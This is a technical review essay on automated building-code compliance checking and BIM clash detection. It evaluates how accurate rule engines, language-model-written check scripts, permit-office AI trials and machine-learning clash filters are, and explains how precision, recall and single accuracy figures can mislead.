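Singapore's current system, CORENET X, is a portal for submitting designs. The government set October 2025 as the date from which new projects with at least 30,000 square metres of floor area had to use it. According to CORENET X's *Model Checker*, the portal's checking tool will eventually have three parts. The first confirms that the IFC file is valid, and the second checks for missing properties and for models from different disciplines that don't line up. The third checks the model against selected regulations,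 such as those on headroom and the size of bicycle parking spaces, where the model contains the necessary data.

In 2026, more than 30 years after CORENET began, the third part was still to come. CORENET X's *About Submission Portal* says the tool covers only the quality check for now and will gradually expand to regulatory compliance. Even after it expands, the tool is meant for "straightforward regulatory requirements", according to *Technological Enablers*, from the building authority, BCA. Officials at the agencies still carry out the regulatory review, and for now the checker mainly tests whether the models they receive are complete enough to review.

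The American attempt focused on the rules rather than the building models. In 2006 the International Code Council produced SMARTcodes, versions of a few of its codes with tags that software could read. The organisation that writes the model codes was therefore also encoding them. Dimyadi and Amor favour this arrangement because anyone else has to redo the encoding by hand after every amendment. Development stopped in 2010 when the money ran out. A British company, AEC3, developed the tagging method further, and by 2012 the Council was working with Solibri and others on a successor called AUTOCodes, which was still a prototype when Dimyadi and Amor wrote. In Australia, a program called BCAider was sold from 1991 until 2005, but its intended successor, DesignCheck, never went into commercial use.

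The US Department of Energy's COMcheck has lasted much better. It tests commercial buildings against energy codes and now supports the 2024 edition of the International Energy Conservation Code. Wan and colleagues connected it to a language model in a demonstration, where COMcheck calculated that a 500-square-metre bank is allowed up to 3,019 watts of lighting. COMcheck has probably lasted because its scope is narrow. Energy codes contain many numerical limits, which a program can test from a short list of inputs such as floor area and insulation values. A government department also updates the encoded rules, so the program doesn't depend on a vendor to keep up with amendments.

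### Provisions that are hard to encode

One article of the Korean Building Act, which Solihin and colleagues quote in full, contains several of the difficulties. The walk from any part of a living room to the nearest stair may normally be no longer than 30 metres. The limit rises to 50 metres if the main structure is fireproof or non-combustible, but only to 40 for apartment blocks of more than 16 storeys. It is 75 metres for certain automated factories with sprinklers and 100 for unmanned ones. Some large underground halls don't get the 50-metre allowance. A programmer has to read a ministry's ordinance to find out which factories qualify, and two other paragraphs for part of the definition of the floor the stairs must lead to.

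With enough patience, a programmer can encode all those exceptions. Vague terms are harder, because the software needs a number where the law gives none. Solihin and colleagues publish part of the Korean article written in BIMRL, a rule language they developed. In their version, a structure counts as non-combustible if more than 80% of its main parts are non-combustible, and one test for sprinkler protection is whether a space contains more than 100 sprinklers. Neither number appears in the article. Both are sensible guesses that could decide whether a building passes, and an engineer who sees only the result wouldn't know they were guesses.

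Other provisions give the decision to an official. Under the occupant load section of the International Building Code, which the City of Maricopa in Arizona reproduces, if a use is missing from the table, the building official picks the listed use that "most nearly resembles" it. The official can also approve a lower number of occupants than the calculation gives, so a restaurant owner could ask the official to accept 150 people in the dining room instead of 200. Software can record such an approval but can't predict it.

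Local amendments multiply the work. In 2024 the Washington State Building Code Council reviewed its amendments to the chapter on exits and recommended keeping its own versions of the occupant load table and of the section on when a room may have one exit. These two provisions decide the dining room example. The council also recommended deleting some amendments because the model code had adopted the same language. A company selling a checker would have to track both kinds of change in every state and city where it has customers.

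The model code also changes. The International Code Council's *2027 International Building Code* revises the occupant load factors for "several space types", based on newer data about how people use them. Where the new edition is in force, a checker that still uses the 2024 table will give wrong answers for those spaces, with no obvious sign of error in the results.

Better rule languages could reduce the work, but none yet covers every need. Solihin and colleagues rated more than 20 languages and tools on 11 criteria, including how well each handles complex rules, and none scored high on all of them. The widest gap was in geometry. The ratings relied partly on their own judgement, and BIMRL was among the languages they rated. But Zhang et al. (2023) studied six sets of healthcare building regulations and similarly found that existing methods worked for only limited types of rule.

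A design can break an encoded rule and still be legal under performance provisions, as it can under the alternatives that American building officials may approve. New Zealand's building code, for example, has 35 technical clauses that state what a building must achieve. Dimyadi and Amor explain that a designer can comply in two ways. One is to follow an "Acceptable Solution", a set of prescriptive requirements that software could test. The other is to propose an "Alternative Solution" supported by calculations or simulations, which usually then goes through an outside review. A program that encodes only the prescriptive requirements can detect departures from the Acceptable Solution, but it can't determine whether the building breaches the code.

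## How accurate are language models as code checkers?

Large language models can read building code provisions as written, so they might reduce the work of translating them into software rules by hand. Researchers and building departments are trying them for answering questions about the code, writing programs that check designs, and judging designs directly from drawings or building models. A language model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

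### Answering questions about the code

If an engineer asks a chatbot how much lighting the code allows in a bank, the answer depends on what the model learned in training. Building-code assistants often add a search step, known as retrieval-augmented generation. Software divides the code into passages, finds the ones that best match the question and passes them to the language model, which bases its answer on them.

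A model can take its answer from a passage that matches the question but doesn't apply. Wan and colleagues asked several models about the bank whose lighting allowance COMcheck calculated as 3,019 watts. The models' answers included the correct figure, but also 5,400, 5,500 and 7,585 watts. The energy standard, ASHRAE 90.1, has one table of limits that a design must meet and another, in an appendix, for rating a building's performance. The models didn't all use the same table. GPT-4 and GPT-5 often took their figures from the appendix, probably because more online examples concern performance ratings. With web search turned on, they got the right answer only sometimes.

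All three wrong answers are too high, so a bank with 5,000 watts of lighting would pass under any of them, even though it exceeds its real allowance by about two-thirds. An answer also looks well supported when it appears beside an excerpt from the real standard, even if the excerpt comes from the wrong table.

Wan and colleagues consistently got the correct figure when COMcheck did the calculation, because the language model only had to turn the question into inputs (the floor area, the building type and the edition of the standard). This works only for provisions that someone has already encoded, and the allowance could still be wrong if the model entered "office" instead of "bank". Wan and colleagues demonstrated the method on one question, which isn't enough to give an error rate. They also compared several models on two other questions, but they measured speed and output length, so their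 conclusion that GPT-4o offered the best balance doesn't cover correctness.

### Writing the checks

To write a check, a language model takes the rule in ordinary language, usually with some guidance on how the building model stores its data, and produces a script. Software runs the script on the building model. If the script crashes, the error message goes back to the language model, which tries again. A person can then compare the results with the building and save the script for later projects. A saved script runs without the language model and gives the same result every time, so it is much easier to audit than a chatbot's answer.

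Early tests mostly measured whether the models' scripts ran. *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling* (Madireddy, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 12 rules and two Revit models, a house and an office building, and compared eight language models on five of the rules. Grok had an average success rate of 77%, compared with 24% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 13% for ChatGPT 4.0. Llama 3.1 and Microsoft Copilot never produced a working script.

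These rates are easy to misread because they are the number of working scripts divided by the number of attempts. Claude and ChatGPT both produced working scripts for all five rules, but Claude needed 3.4 corrections on average and ChatGPT needed 6.8. The researchers also had to tell the models, all of which are now old, where Revit stores certain objects, such as stairs and plumbing fixtures.

A script can run without errors and still check the wrong thing. One rule sets a minimum width of 36 inches for a house's required exit. The printed output for the house lists 14 doors and marks nine as failing, including two that are less than 16 inches wide. Doors that narrow are more likely to be cupboard doors than the required exit, so some of the nine failures are probably false alarms.

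The error in the ventilation check was more dangerous because it could let an office with too little outdoor air pass. The rule requires 5 cubic feet of outdoor air per minute for each person in an office, plus 0.06 for each square foot of floor. As Madireddy and colleagues describe it, the script tested only the floor-area part. An office of 1,000 square feet with five people needs 25 + 60 = 85 cubic feet per minute, but the script would pass it at 60.

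Alnuzha and Bloch (2026), in *Integrating large language models and knowledge graphs for adaptive design review*, checked the results as well as the code. Their tool works inside Revit and stores rules with the code for checking them. In their first experiment, they made 30 requests for six stored rules, varying the wording, and the tool picked the right rule every time. Using a stored rule about window sills, the tool passed 48 of a building's 182 windows and failed 134. The researchers confirmed all 182 results by hand.

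In the second experiment, in January 2026, the researchers asked a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write code for four new rules, five times each. Each time, the model had up to three attempts to produce code that compiled, meaning that the computer could turn it into a running program. It succeeded all five times on both the rule about the span and depth of beams and the rule about minimum door width. It succeeded three times on whether bathroom doors open outwards, and once on whether those doors hit furniture or plumbing fixtures.

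That makes 14 successes in 20 trials, or 70%, but the overall rate depends on which rules are tested. The two spatial rules averaged 40%. In a set with three spatial rules for every simple one, the same success rates on each type would give 55% overall.

One of the six failures was code that wouldn't compile, and the other five ran normally but gave wrong results. The automatic correction step can't help with those five because there is no error message to send back, so someone has to notice that the results don't match the building. Alnuzha and Bloch suggest that a user who can't read code should put deliberate violations into a test model and see whether the new check finds them. This is good advice because the tool saves any code the user approves, so a mistake in a check will recur on every later project.

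The researchers' test of bathroom doors shows why a test building needs to contain violations. Every bathroom door in the building already opened outwards, so a script that approved all doors without checking them would have counted as a success. They later ran each successful script on a different building, though, and the results matched their manual checks.

### Checks for buildings the model hasn't seen

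Fuchs and colleagues ran a harder test, in which every check had to work on unfamiliar buildings. They used GLM-4.7, an older model than the GLM models that did well in the structural tests. For each of the 16 rules, it wrote a script using four buildings with known answers. A second agent tried the script on four more buildings and sent back hints. The researchers then scored the resulting script on another four buildings.

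They scored the scripts with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The average was 0.55 on the first four buildings and 0.40 on the last four. Many scripts relied on details of the earlier buildings, such as the name of a property, that differed in the later ones. Scores also varied widely between rules, as these results from the last four buildings show.

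| Check | Faults present | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors and windows are on the same floor as their wall | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| A wheelchair turning circle fits | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Stair risers are 100 to 180 mm high | 3 | 30% | 100% |
| Rooms of 50 square metres or more have two doors | 25 | 80% | 16% |
| No components are wrongly inside rooms | 17 | 60% | 18% |
| Doors have enough clearance on both sides | 11 | 0% | 0% |

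The riser check found all three faults but also raised seven false alarms. The two-door check reported five rooms, four of them correctly, and missed another 21 faulty rooms. The two-door check is far more dangerous, but an engineer who saw only the reports would trust it more because most of its reports were correct.

Rules that require the software to construct new geometry had an average F1 of only 0.21, compared with 0.57 for rules that derive a simple value from stored data. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that current language models can't reliably reason about geometry. Alnuzha and Bloch attribute this weakness to the models being designed for language rather than space. The turning circle is an exception because, according to Fuchs and colleagues, fitting a circle into a room's outline requires no assumptions about how the designer modeled the building.

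Newer evidence counts against the stronger claim. In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on ten requirements from Singapore's codes of practice, including those for parking bays, stair widths, sewer lines and escape routes. With their full method, the scripts from GPT-5.5 agreed with experts' labels 97.6% of the time on a test set of 270 building elements. The scripts were right on all 16 elements for the stair-width requirement and all 43 for the escape-route requirement, which involves searching for paths through rooms and doors.

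The method gives the language model much more help than Alnuzha and Bloch's tool does. Experts first write out the requirement as a flow chart and label the relevant elements in a training model of a building. One AI agent then plans the script, another writes it, and a third runs it on the training model and reports where its results differ from the experts' labels. The agents repeat this for up to 30 rounds. The four models averaged 47% when they wrote the script from the requirement alone, with no building to try it on, and 85% with the full method.

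Accuracy also depended on the language model. DeepSeek-v4-flash, which an organisation can run on its own servers, reached 95.4% with the full method. A compressed version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, running on a single desktop machine, reached only 55.6%. On the sewer requirement, where a script has to identify which manholes a run of pipes connects, it scored 4%, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5.

Anand and colleagues also tried to catch scripts that take shortcuts. One of their parking bays lies on a floor sloping at 25 degrees. It is 5.05 metres long, which satisfies the 4.8-metre minimum, but it measures only about 4.6 metres from above, so a script that measures it that way will wrongly fail it. Scripts could also mark a doubtful element as incomplete in the model or as needing a manual check, instead of passing or failing it.

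A building department would probably still get less than 97.6%. The researchers scored the best version of each script, which they identified using the test answers, and nobody would have those answers on a real project. The same team prepared the training and test models, while Fuchs and colleagues collected theirs from several sources. The flow charts also settled what each requirement meant before the language model was used. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 can program difficult geometry, but little evidence of whether it can interpret a code. GPT-5.5's average cost of $4.59 per requirement excludes the experts' time.

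Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, studied that earlier step, turning the text of a regulation into the outline of a program. They had 732 Singapore provisions paired with working scripts. They reduced each script to the names and arrangement of its parts, leaving out the code inside, and trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 664 of the pairs.

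They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. For each provision, the model wrote 16 outlines, and a program scored each one by its overlap with the human programmers' version. If the programmers' outline had parts A, B and C and the model's had A, B and D, the score was 0.5, because the two outlines shared two of the four different parts. Training then favoured the outlines that scored above the average of the 16.

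On the 68 remaining provisions, an outline from the trained model needed about 22 edits to match the programmers' version, compared with 24 for GLM-4.7, 30 for GPT-5.2 and 34 for Claude Opus 4.5. The trained model had seen hundreds of examples of the project's naming habits, while the general models saw one or two similar examples with each question, and a sensible but different function name counted as a mismatch. The results therefore don't show that a small model writes better checks than Claude. Even after the reinforcement stage, the trained model's outlines contained an average of 18.6 parts that weren't in the programmers' version, down from 21.6. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured similarity to the programmers' version, not whether the finished checks would work.

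None of these studies tested models released since September 2026, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which drew Gallagher's house. The newest model tested, GPT-5.5, did far better than the older ones, but on an easier test.

### Judging a design directly

A language model can also compare the design with the building code directly, without writing a script that someone can save and inspect. With PDF drawings, the system must first find the rooms, doors, dimensions and schedules on the sheets. It then retrieves the provisions that apply, compares them with what it found and writes a comment for the reviewer. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026), which deals with homes, follows this order and describes interpreting the rules as one of the most complex stages.

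Errors accumulate over the steps of a check. If a system reads the right dimension, picks the right provision and compares the two correctly 95% of the time each, and the errors are independent, it will get all three right for only about 86% of items. The best models have become good at reading dimensions, as GPT-6 Astra's answers about the bridge and tunnel drawings showed. Wan and colleagues used text recognition to turn a lighting schedule from a design document into a table, but they present this as a case study and give no error rate.

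Direct reading suits permit offices that receive PDFs instead of building models. It might also catch mistakes that a fixed rule would miss. For example, a language model that looks at the whole sheet could detect tables and chairs in the restaurant room labelled "storage" and flag the label. Existing systems don't necessarily do this. Alnuzha and Bloch describe a 2026 system by Iversen and Huang in which a language model handled the whole process for 130 clauses of Norway's building regulations. It covered only geometric requirements, and the designer still had to enter each room's intended use, so a wrong label would have gone through. The system also didn't distinguish designs that break a rule from designs that lack the data to test it.

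The language model has to repeat all of this for every design, and its verdict may change from one run to the next. If the same model also drafted the design, it may misread a provision the same way in drafting and in checking.

### Trials in permit offices

Seattle has published figures from a trial of CivCheck, a commercial plan review tool. The Daily Journal of Commerce's *Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?* (2026) reported them in July as 87% accuracy in finding completeness issues and 92% in assessing design compliance. The two figures measure different things, and neither is accuracy in the ordinary sense.

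In the City of Seattle's own evaluation, CivCheck found 87% of the errors that manual reviewers had identified in intake screening, where staff check whether an application contains everything the city needs. This figure measures recall against the reviewers' findings, so it doesn't account for false alarms or errors that both the software and the reviewers missed.

The 92% comes from plan review and is the share of cases in which city reviewers agreed with the software's assessment. It includes agreement on compliant items as well as violations, so it doesn't show how many violations the software caught. Reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Clariti's *How Seattle used AI to address the root cause of permit delays*, a vendor's account of the project, lists inconsistent reviewers among the problems the city wanted to solve and says they sometimes gave applicants contradictory feedback.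 The software may therefore have been right in some of the 8% of cases where reviewers disagreed with it.

The trial covered 34 completeness checks and 67 compliance checks, which the project group picked because it thought software could assess them. The applications were for homes under Seattle's residential code, not for larger buildings such as the Austin office. According to the evaluation, accuracy improved during the trial as CivCheck calibrated the tool. That is encouraging for future use, but the tool was still changing while the city measured it, so the figures don't reliably show how accurate a finished product would be.

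The City of Seattle (2026) says in its public summary that software can automate many of the compliance checks that applicants fail most often, but that the city's codes contain thousands of requirements, some conceptually complex. Sixty-seven checks are therefore at most a few percent of the total. The city expects to cover a larger share of the completeness checks, which are fewer and simpler to program.

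The size of the code also limits how much time the software can save. In 2025, the mayor's office thought the programme could cut housing review cycles by half or more, according to GeekWire's *Seattle to deploy AI to speed up housing and small business permit*. After the trial, the city wrote that the number of checks made it hard to eliminate entire cycles. An application needs another round if it has one unresolved violation, and the software may not cover the provision violated. Reviewers would also have about five results to correct if all 67 of the software's checks applied to an application and they disagreed with 8% of the results.

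Bellevue, Washington, is testing AI for research, customer inquiries and application screening. *Bellevue reports early success with AI assisted permitting* (2026), from the local home builders' association MBAKS, reports that staff gave positive feedback on the tools' accuracy, though such feedback isn't a measurement of accuracy. The city aims to reduce resubmittals by 50% and pre-application inquiries by 30%. Those inquiries are part of a workload of roughly 20,000 staff hours a year. Human reviewers will continue to make the permitting decisions.

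### Why one accuracy figure can mislead

Most items in a competent design comply with the code, so a checker can score high accuracy by passing nearly everything. In Alnuzha and Bloch's one successful run of the test for collisions with bathroom doors, 45 of the 46 items passed. A program that passed all 46 without examining them would have been 98% accurate but missed the one that failed.

Averages can have the same effect. The slab check written for Fuchs and colleagues missed all three of the faulty slabs in the final four buildings, yet its F1 score averaged over those buildings was 0.75, because it scored 1 on each of the three buildings without faulty slabs by correctly reporting none. For this reason, Fuchs and colleagues rely mainly on a second F1 score, which pools the results from all the buildings and was zero for the slab check.

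Because violations are rare, false alarms can also outnumber the violations a program finds. Suppose a design has 1,000 items to check, of which 20 break the code, and a program correctly judges 92% of the compliant items and 92% of the violations. It will find about 18 of the 20 violations, but it will also flag 8% of the 980 compliant items, or about 78. Fewer than one in five of the items it flags will be actual violations. Even if the program were right 98% of the time on both, half the items it flagged would be false alarms.

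An accuracy figure also counts a false alarm and a false pass as one error each, though their consequences are very different. If an engineer needs five minutes to dismiss a false alarm, 78 of them take six and a half hours, but the engineer can see how much time is being spent. A false pass creates no extra work at first. If a later reviewer catches it, the designer has to revise the drawings, and if nobody does, the owner gets a building with a door that is too narrow or a dining room with too few exits.

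A developer can usually reduce false passes by accepting more false alarms, for example by having the program flag every case in which data is missing. This makes sense for a first check before an engineer's review, as long as the engineer still has time to read the reports properly.

Precision and recall together show that trade-off. Shi and colleagues cite a 2017 system, built with older language-processing methods, that checked designs against the concrete chapter of the 2009 International Building Code. It found 98.7% of violations with a precision of 87.6%, so it missed about one violation in 77, and about one in eight of its reports was a false alarm.

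## How many reported clashes are real, and how many conflicts are missed?

A design can satisfy every provision of the building code and still be impossible to build because a duct and a beam occupy the same space. Clash detection software finds such overlaps well, but it reports so many that someone has to work out which ones matter. It also misses conflicts that don't involve shape.

### From separate models to a list of clashes

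A BIM coordinator usually loads the architectural, structural, mechanical, electrical and plumbing models into one program and runs the comparison. In *Automating clash relevance filtering in BIM-based multidisciplinary coordination using machine learning*, Ailem and Boton studied this process on public buildings such as schools and hospitals. The first run in Navisworks, a widely used Autodesk program, reported an average of 10,000 clashes.

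Comparing every object's exact shape with every other's would take too long. Juszczyk, Vaišnoras and colleagues (2025), in *Quality and Reliability of IFC/BIM Models for Public Educational Facilities Construction Projects*, examined the models of two kindergartens and a school in Vilnius. One kindergarten's water and sewage model has 16,081 objects, or about 129 million pairs. BIMvision, the software in that study, therefore starts with bounding boxes, which are quick to compare. It divides the model with planes, groups nearby boxes and compares boxes only within a group.

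Two elements whose boxes overlap are only a candidate clash. The box around a diagonal brace fills most of the bay it crosses, so a duct could pass through the box and still be a metre away from the steel. The software then compares the exact shapes of each candidate pair. The user sets a tolerance, the smallest overlap the software will report. With a tolerance of 10 mm, a pipe that cuts 6 mm into a wall won't appear in the results.

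Finally, the coordinator or an add-on groups related reports. If a duct in the Austin office runs too high and cuts through ten beams, the software reports ten clashes, but lowering the duct once fixes them all. In *A Graph-Based Method for Semi-Automating Clash Grouping and Resolution*, Karimi treats the clashing components as a network so that a coordinator can review connected clashes together.

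A duct that overlaps a beam is a hard clash. In a clearance clash, the objects don't touch but leave too little space, for example for a technician to open an electrical panel. Software can find this kind only if someone has set a minimum distance or modelled the empty space as an object. A scheduling clash is a conflict of timing. Procore, a construction software company, gives the example of drywall that goes up before the ductwork behind it. To find one, software needs a model that links objects to installation dates.

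The coordinator also has to decide which models to compare. Juszczyk and colleagues describe the usual practice in Lithuanian public projects, where five discipline models go through 15 tests. Five tests check a model against itself, and ten check one model against another. A matrix sets the order of the tests. Such matrices typically also rank the disciplines, so that when two clash, the one that can change its design more easily has to do so.

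### How many of the reports matter?

Most irrelevant clashes are real overlaps in the model. For example, if a pipe has to pass through a wall and nobody has modelled the hole, the software correctly reports an overlap. The builder will make the hole anyway, so the designers may have nothing to change. buildingSMART, the organisation that develops the IFC format, tells designers to check manually whether each clash is relevant.

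Researchers therefore need a standard of relevance before they can measure precision. In *Detecting Design Conflicts Using Building Information Models*, Hartmann (2010) counted a clash as relevant if it had caused a coordination problem during construction. This standard was unusually good because the building was already finished and its builders had documented the problems that came up on site.

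Hartmann gave 43 civil engineering students an hour to find clashes in the design of a three-storey Dutch office of about 1,500 square metres. Fourteen worked from 42 sheets of drawings, 14 used Navisworks with an ordinary model of about 3,000 objects, and 15 used Navisworks with the same model sorted by trade and type of object.

The table compares these results with those from Vilnius and from two public buildings in Ailem and Boton's study. The student figures are totals of everyone's reports, so a clash is counted once for each student who found it.

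| Project | Method | Tolerance | Who judged relevance | Share irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care facility and university | Navisworks | Not reported | Two BIM coordinators | 32% of 7,313 clashes |
| Dutch office | Students with drawings | None | Site records | 19% of 31 reports |
| Dutch office | Students with Navisworks, ordinary model | Not reported | Site records | 70% of 50 reports |
| Dutch office | Students with Navisworks, sorted model | Not reported | Site records | 56% of 62 reports |
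| Two kindergartens and a school | BIMvision | 10, 5 and 1 mm | Nobody | Not measured |

The students had already picked out the clashes they thought important, so a larger share of the raw Navisworks output would probably have been irrelevant. The students with drawings reported fewer clashes, but far more of their reports were relevant.

The 32% is weak evidence. Ailem and Boton write that irrelevant clashes outnumber real ones in their data, yet in their test results the real ones are more than twice as numerous. They took their initial labels from statuses stored in Navisworks and treated "Resolved" as irrelevant, although a resolved clash may be a real one that someone has fixed. Two coordinators then corrected the labels by hand without a formal protocol, and the researchers didn't measure how often the two agreed. Any clash with an unrecognised status counted as real, which would lower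 the irrelevant share.

Higher estimates are common. Nguyen (2026) writes in *Advancing Clash Resolution in Digital Construction Models* that more than half of reported clashes have little or no effect on construction, and Ailem and Boton mention false positive rates of up to 60%. Both figures come from earlier work, and neither comes with a stated tolerance, so they are rough guides at best.

### Why the counts differ

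The Vilnius study shows how much the number of reported clashes depends on the tolerance. Its totals for each building add up the clashes within each of seven discipline models and exclude clashes between disciplines.

| Building | Floor area | Clashes at 10 mm | At 5 mm | At 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten 1 | 3,340 m² | 7,641 | 10,301 | 28,039 |
| Kindergarten 2 | 3,454 m² | 1,811 | 2,476 | 3,573 |
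| School | 11,782 m² | 18,750 | 21,807 | 39,664 |

Reducing the tolerance from 10 mm to 1 mm roughly doubled the number of reported clashes for the school and the second kindergarten, and nearly quadrupled it for the first kindergarten. In the school's electrical model, the number rose from 6 to 4,042. If a study reports the share of irrelevant clashes but not the tolerance, readers can't tell whether a different setting would have removed most of them.

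The two kindergartens are almost the same size, but at 1 mm the first has nearly eight times as many clashes as the second. Different teams modelled them in different software, so the gap probably reflects modelling habits more than the difficulty of the buildings.

The volume of an overlap can be a poor guide to whether a clash matters. Juszczyk and colleagues regard most tiny overlaps as "collision noise" from imperfect modelling, and they suggest that larger ones are more likely to affect construction. But the clash they use as an illustration is a structural wall that overlaps a piece of insulation by about 2.1 cubic metres, which looks more like a modelling shortcut than a problem on site. A 100 mm pipe through the 10 mm web of a steel beam overlaps it by less than 80 cubic centimetres, but it would stop the installer.

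The software also can't always calculate a clash's volume. In the first kindergarten's heating model, 93% of the clashes at 1 mm had a recorded volume of zero, apparently because one or both objects were not closed solids. Sorting by volume would put them at the bottom of the list, however serious they were.

The share of irrelevant clashes also depends on whether related clashes are grouped. Suppose the design with the duct through ten beams also has ten trivial overlaps. If every clash is counted separately, 10 of the 20 are irrelevant (50%), but if the duct's ten clashes are grouped as one problem, 10 of 11 are (91%). The difference can be larger in practice because, as Nguyen notes, a single crossing of a pipe and a beam often produces dozens of reports.

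For the same reasons, clash counts from one project may be a poor guide to the next. In *Origins and probabilities of MEP and structural design clashes* (2018), Pärn and colleagues fitted probability distributions to the clashes between building services and structure on a real project, partly to help forecast clashes on later ones. The gap between the two kindergartens suggests that such forecasts would be of much use only if the projects were modelled in similar ways and checked with the same tolerance.

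### What the software misses

Researchers could measure the software's recall by comparing its list of conflicts with those found on site, since builders will eventually discover any two objects that can't fit in the same space.

Leite and colleagues came closest to such a test. In 2009 they compared three sets of clashes from one project, according to Juszczyk and colleagues: those people had found on 2D drawings, those software had found in a model, and those discovered on site. *Analysis of modeling effort and impact of different levels of detail* (Leite, Akcamete and colleagues, 2011) then found that automatic detection had consistently higher recall but low precision in coordinating mechanical, electrical and plumbing designs. That supports using the software, but it doesn't give a general rate at which software misses conflicts.

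Hartmann's results are less favourable to the software. Students using drawings and students using the sorted model each found an average of 1.8 relevant clashes, compared with 1.1 for students using the ordinary model. The differences were not statistically significant, but groups of about 14 are too small to rule out a real difference. None of the students had used Navisworks before, so the experiment tested beginners, not experienced coordinators. Calculating recall from these averages would require the total number of problems on site.

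*Beyond the Clash* (Mehrbod, Staub-French and colleagues, 2019) cites a report that the team on a large hospital project identified over 3 million clashes and resolved over 2.4 million of them before construction. The team therefore resolved about 80% of the clashes it knew about, but this figure doesn't measure recall because it leaves out every conflict the software didn't report.

Records from a site would also miss some conflicts. A plumber who finds a cable tray in the way may move the pipe and tell nobody, so recall calculated from the records would be too high. *Investigating the Causes of Missing Field Detected Issues from BIM-Based Construction Coordination* used interviews with experts, which can help explain why coordination misses a conflict but can't show how often it does.

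Other conflicts reach the site even though the coordinators found them. Mehrbod and colleagues observed more than 90 design meetings for a museum in Edmonton and a university building in Vancouver. At the last meeting they observed for the university building, two months before construction ended, 28% of the documented issues were still unresolved. In one case, the team recorded that ducts and electrical equipment had to share a tight space above a ceiling. A week later the electrical designer's representative asked why anyone had flagged it, and the week after that the mechanical contractor couldn't find the place in the model. The coordinator proposed a solution eight meetings later, but nobody ever recorded the issue as resolved.

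Some of the 28% may have been settled by email or phone. But most of the contractors who later reviewed the unresolved issues said fixing them on site had added unexpected costs.

### Filters that learn from past decisions

Reviewing thousands of clashes takes so long that researchers have trained software to predict which ones a coordinator would dismiss. Hu and Castro-Lacouture (2018), in *Clash Relevance Prediction in BIM-Based Design Coordination Using Bayesian Statistics*, compared three statistical methods that learn from earlier projects and combined them by majority vote. Lin and Huang (2019) added hand-written rules to machine learning. *Clash Relevance Prediction in BIM Model Coordination Using Artificial Neural Network* (2024) reported a precision of over 80% across all major disciplines, but precision doesn't measure how many real clashes a filter wrongly discards.

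Ailem and Boton give enough detail about their newer filter to work that out. They built it as a plug-in for Navisworks, using 36,562 clashes from the care facility and the university. For each clash, the plug-in records what the two objects are, which disciplines they belong to and how they overlap. It also applies some rules of thumb, such as flagging a pipe or duct that crosses another object at a right angle as a probable intentional penetration.

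The researchers tried three machine-learning methods and a combination of all three. On the test clashes, the combination kept 4,699 of the 4,964 real ones and removed 2,299 of the 2,349 irrelevant ones, for a recall of 94.7% and a precision of 98.9%. The paper's summary of results gives the share of real clashes kept as 98%, but the counts don't support that.

Ailem and Boton prefer the combination, but one of its parts, XGBoost, may be the better choice for a safety check. XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, dropped 232 real clashes, while the combination dropped 265. It let through 81 irrelevant clashes instead of 50, but an engineer can dismiss the extra 31 fairly quickly.

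In the test set, 68% of the clashes were real. If only 20% had been real, the same filter would have had a precision of about 92%. The test probably also makes the filter look better than it is, because the test clashes seem to come from the same two buildings as the training clashes. If a duct hits ten beams, eight of those clashes may be in the training data and the other two, nearly identical, in the test set.

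A trial of the finished plug-in gave much weaker results. Experienced coordinators kept 59 clashes as real, while the plug-in kept 195. Given the counts, at most 57 of the plug-in's clashes (29%) could match the coordinators'. This comparison may be unfair to the plug-in, because the coordinators grouped their clashes, so one of their entries could cover several of the plug-in's.

More worryingly, the plug-in seems to have discarded the only clash between the structural and ventilation models that the coordinators thought worth fixing, a duct that ran into the ground. It kept six pipes through floors and one ventilation outlet in the ground. The outlet may be the same object as the duct, listed under a different name. Between plumbing and ventilation, the plug-in kept 18 clashes and the coordinators kept 20.

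A filter like this might also do worse on AI-drafted designs, because it infers each object's discipline from its category in the building model. The AI models that redrew bridge drawings often put objects on the wrong layer. If a drafting tool similarly puts an object in the wrong category, the filter will assess its clashes as though it were a different kind of object.

### The real clashes a filter discards

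In a hypothetical project, clash detection reports 5,000 clashes, of which 1,000 are real, so precision is 20%. The design contains 1,250 conflicts, so recall is 80% and 250 conflicts go unreported.

The coordinator then applies a filter that keeps 900 of the real clashes and has a precision of 80%. The list shrinks to 900/0.8 = 1,125 reports, of which 225 are false alarms. The filter discards 3,875 reports, including 100 real clashes. Recall for the whole process falls from 80% to 72%, and the number of missed conflicts rises from 250 to 350.

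If each report takes two minutes to review, the filter saves about 129 hours, or 78 minutes for every real clash it drops. Moving a duct that is already hanging from the ceiling could easily take longer. Mehrbod and colleagues cite an estimate that some design errors cost more than $26,000 each. But a coordinator reading all 5,000 reports would probably miss some real clashes too, so the filter should be compared with what people find in an unfiltered list, rather than with all 1,000 real clashes.

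What happens to the 100 clashes depends on how the filter records them. Ailem and Boton's plug-in marks each clash in Navisworks as "Active" or "Resolved", so a real clash that the filter wrongly discards gets the same status as one that a designer has fixed. An engineer who reads the log later has no reason to recheck that clash unless another run of the software brings it back. A separate status, such as "dismissed by filter", would avoid this.

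The coordinator could also check a random sample of the discarded reports. In the invented project, about five in every 200 would be real clashes, enough to show that the filter was losing some. If the sample included a type of clash that should never be dropped, such as a duct through a beam, the coordinator could exempt that type from the filter.

A filter can drop many clashes without hiding the conflict that caused them. If a duct hits ten beams and the filter discards nine of the clashes, the coordinator can still find the duct from the tenth. A conflict is missed when the filter discards all of its clashes, which tends to happen to conflicts that produced only one or two. Ailem and Boton counted individual clashes, so the share of conflicts that kept at least one clash could be higher or lower than their recall of 94.7%.

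### Conflicts without an overlap

Mehrbod and colleagues classified 218 issues from the two Canadian projects, 120 from the museum and 98 from the university building. Physical conflicts, such as clashes and blocked access, made up 33%. Another 46% came from the design process, for example when two disciplines designed their systems without regard to each other. The remaining 21% came from flaws in the models, such as missing objects or information.

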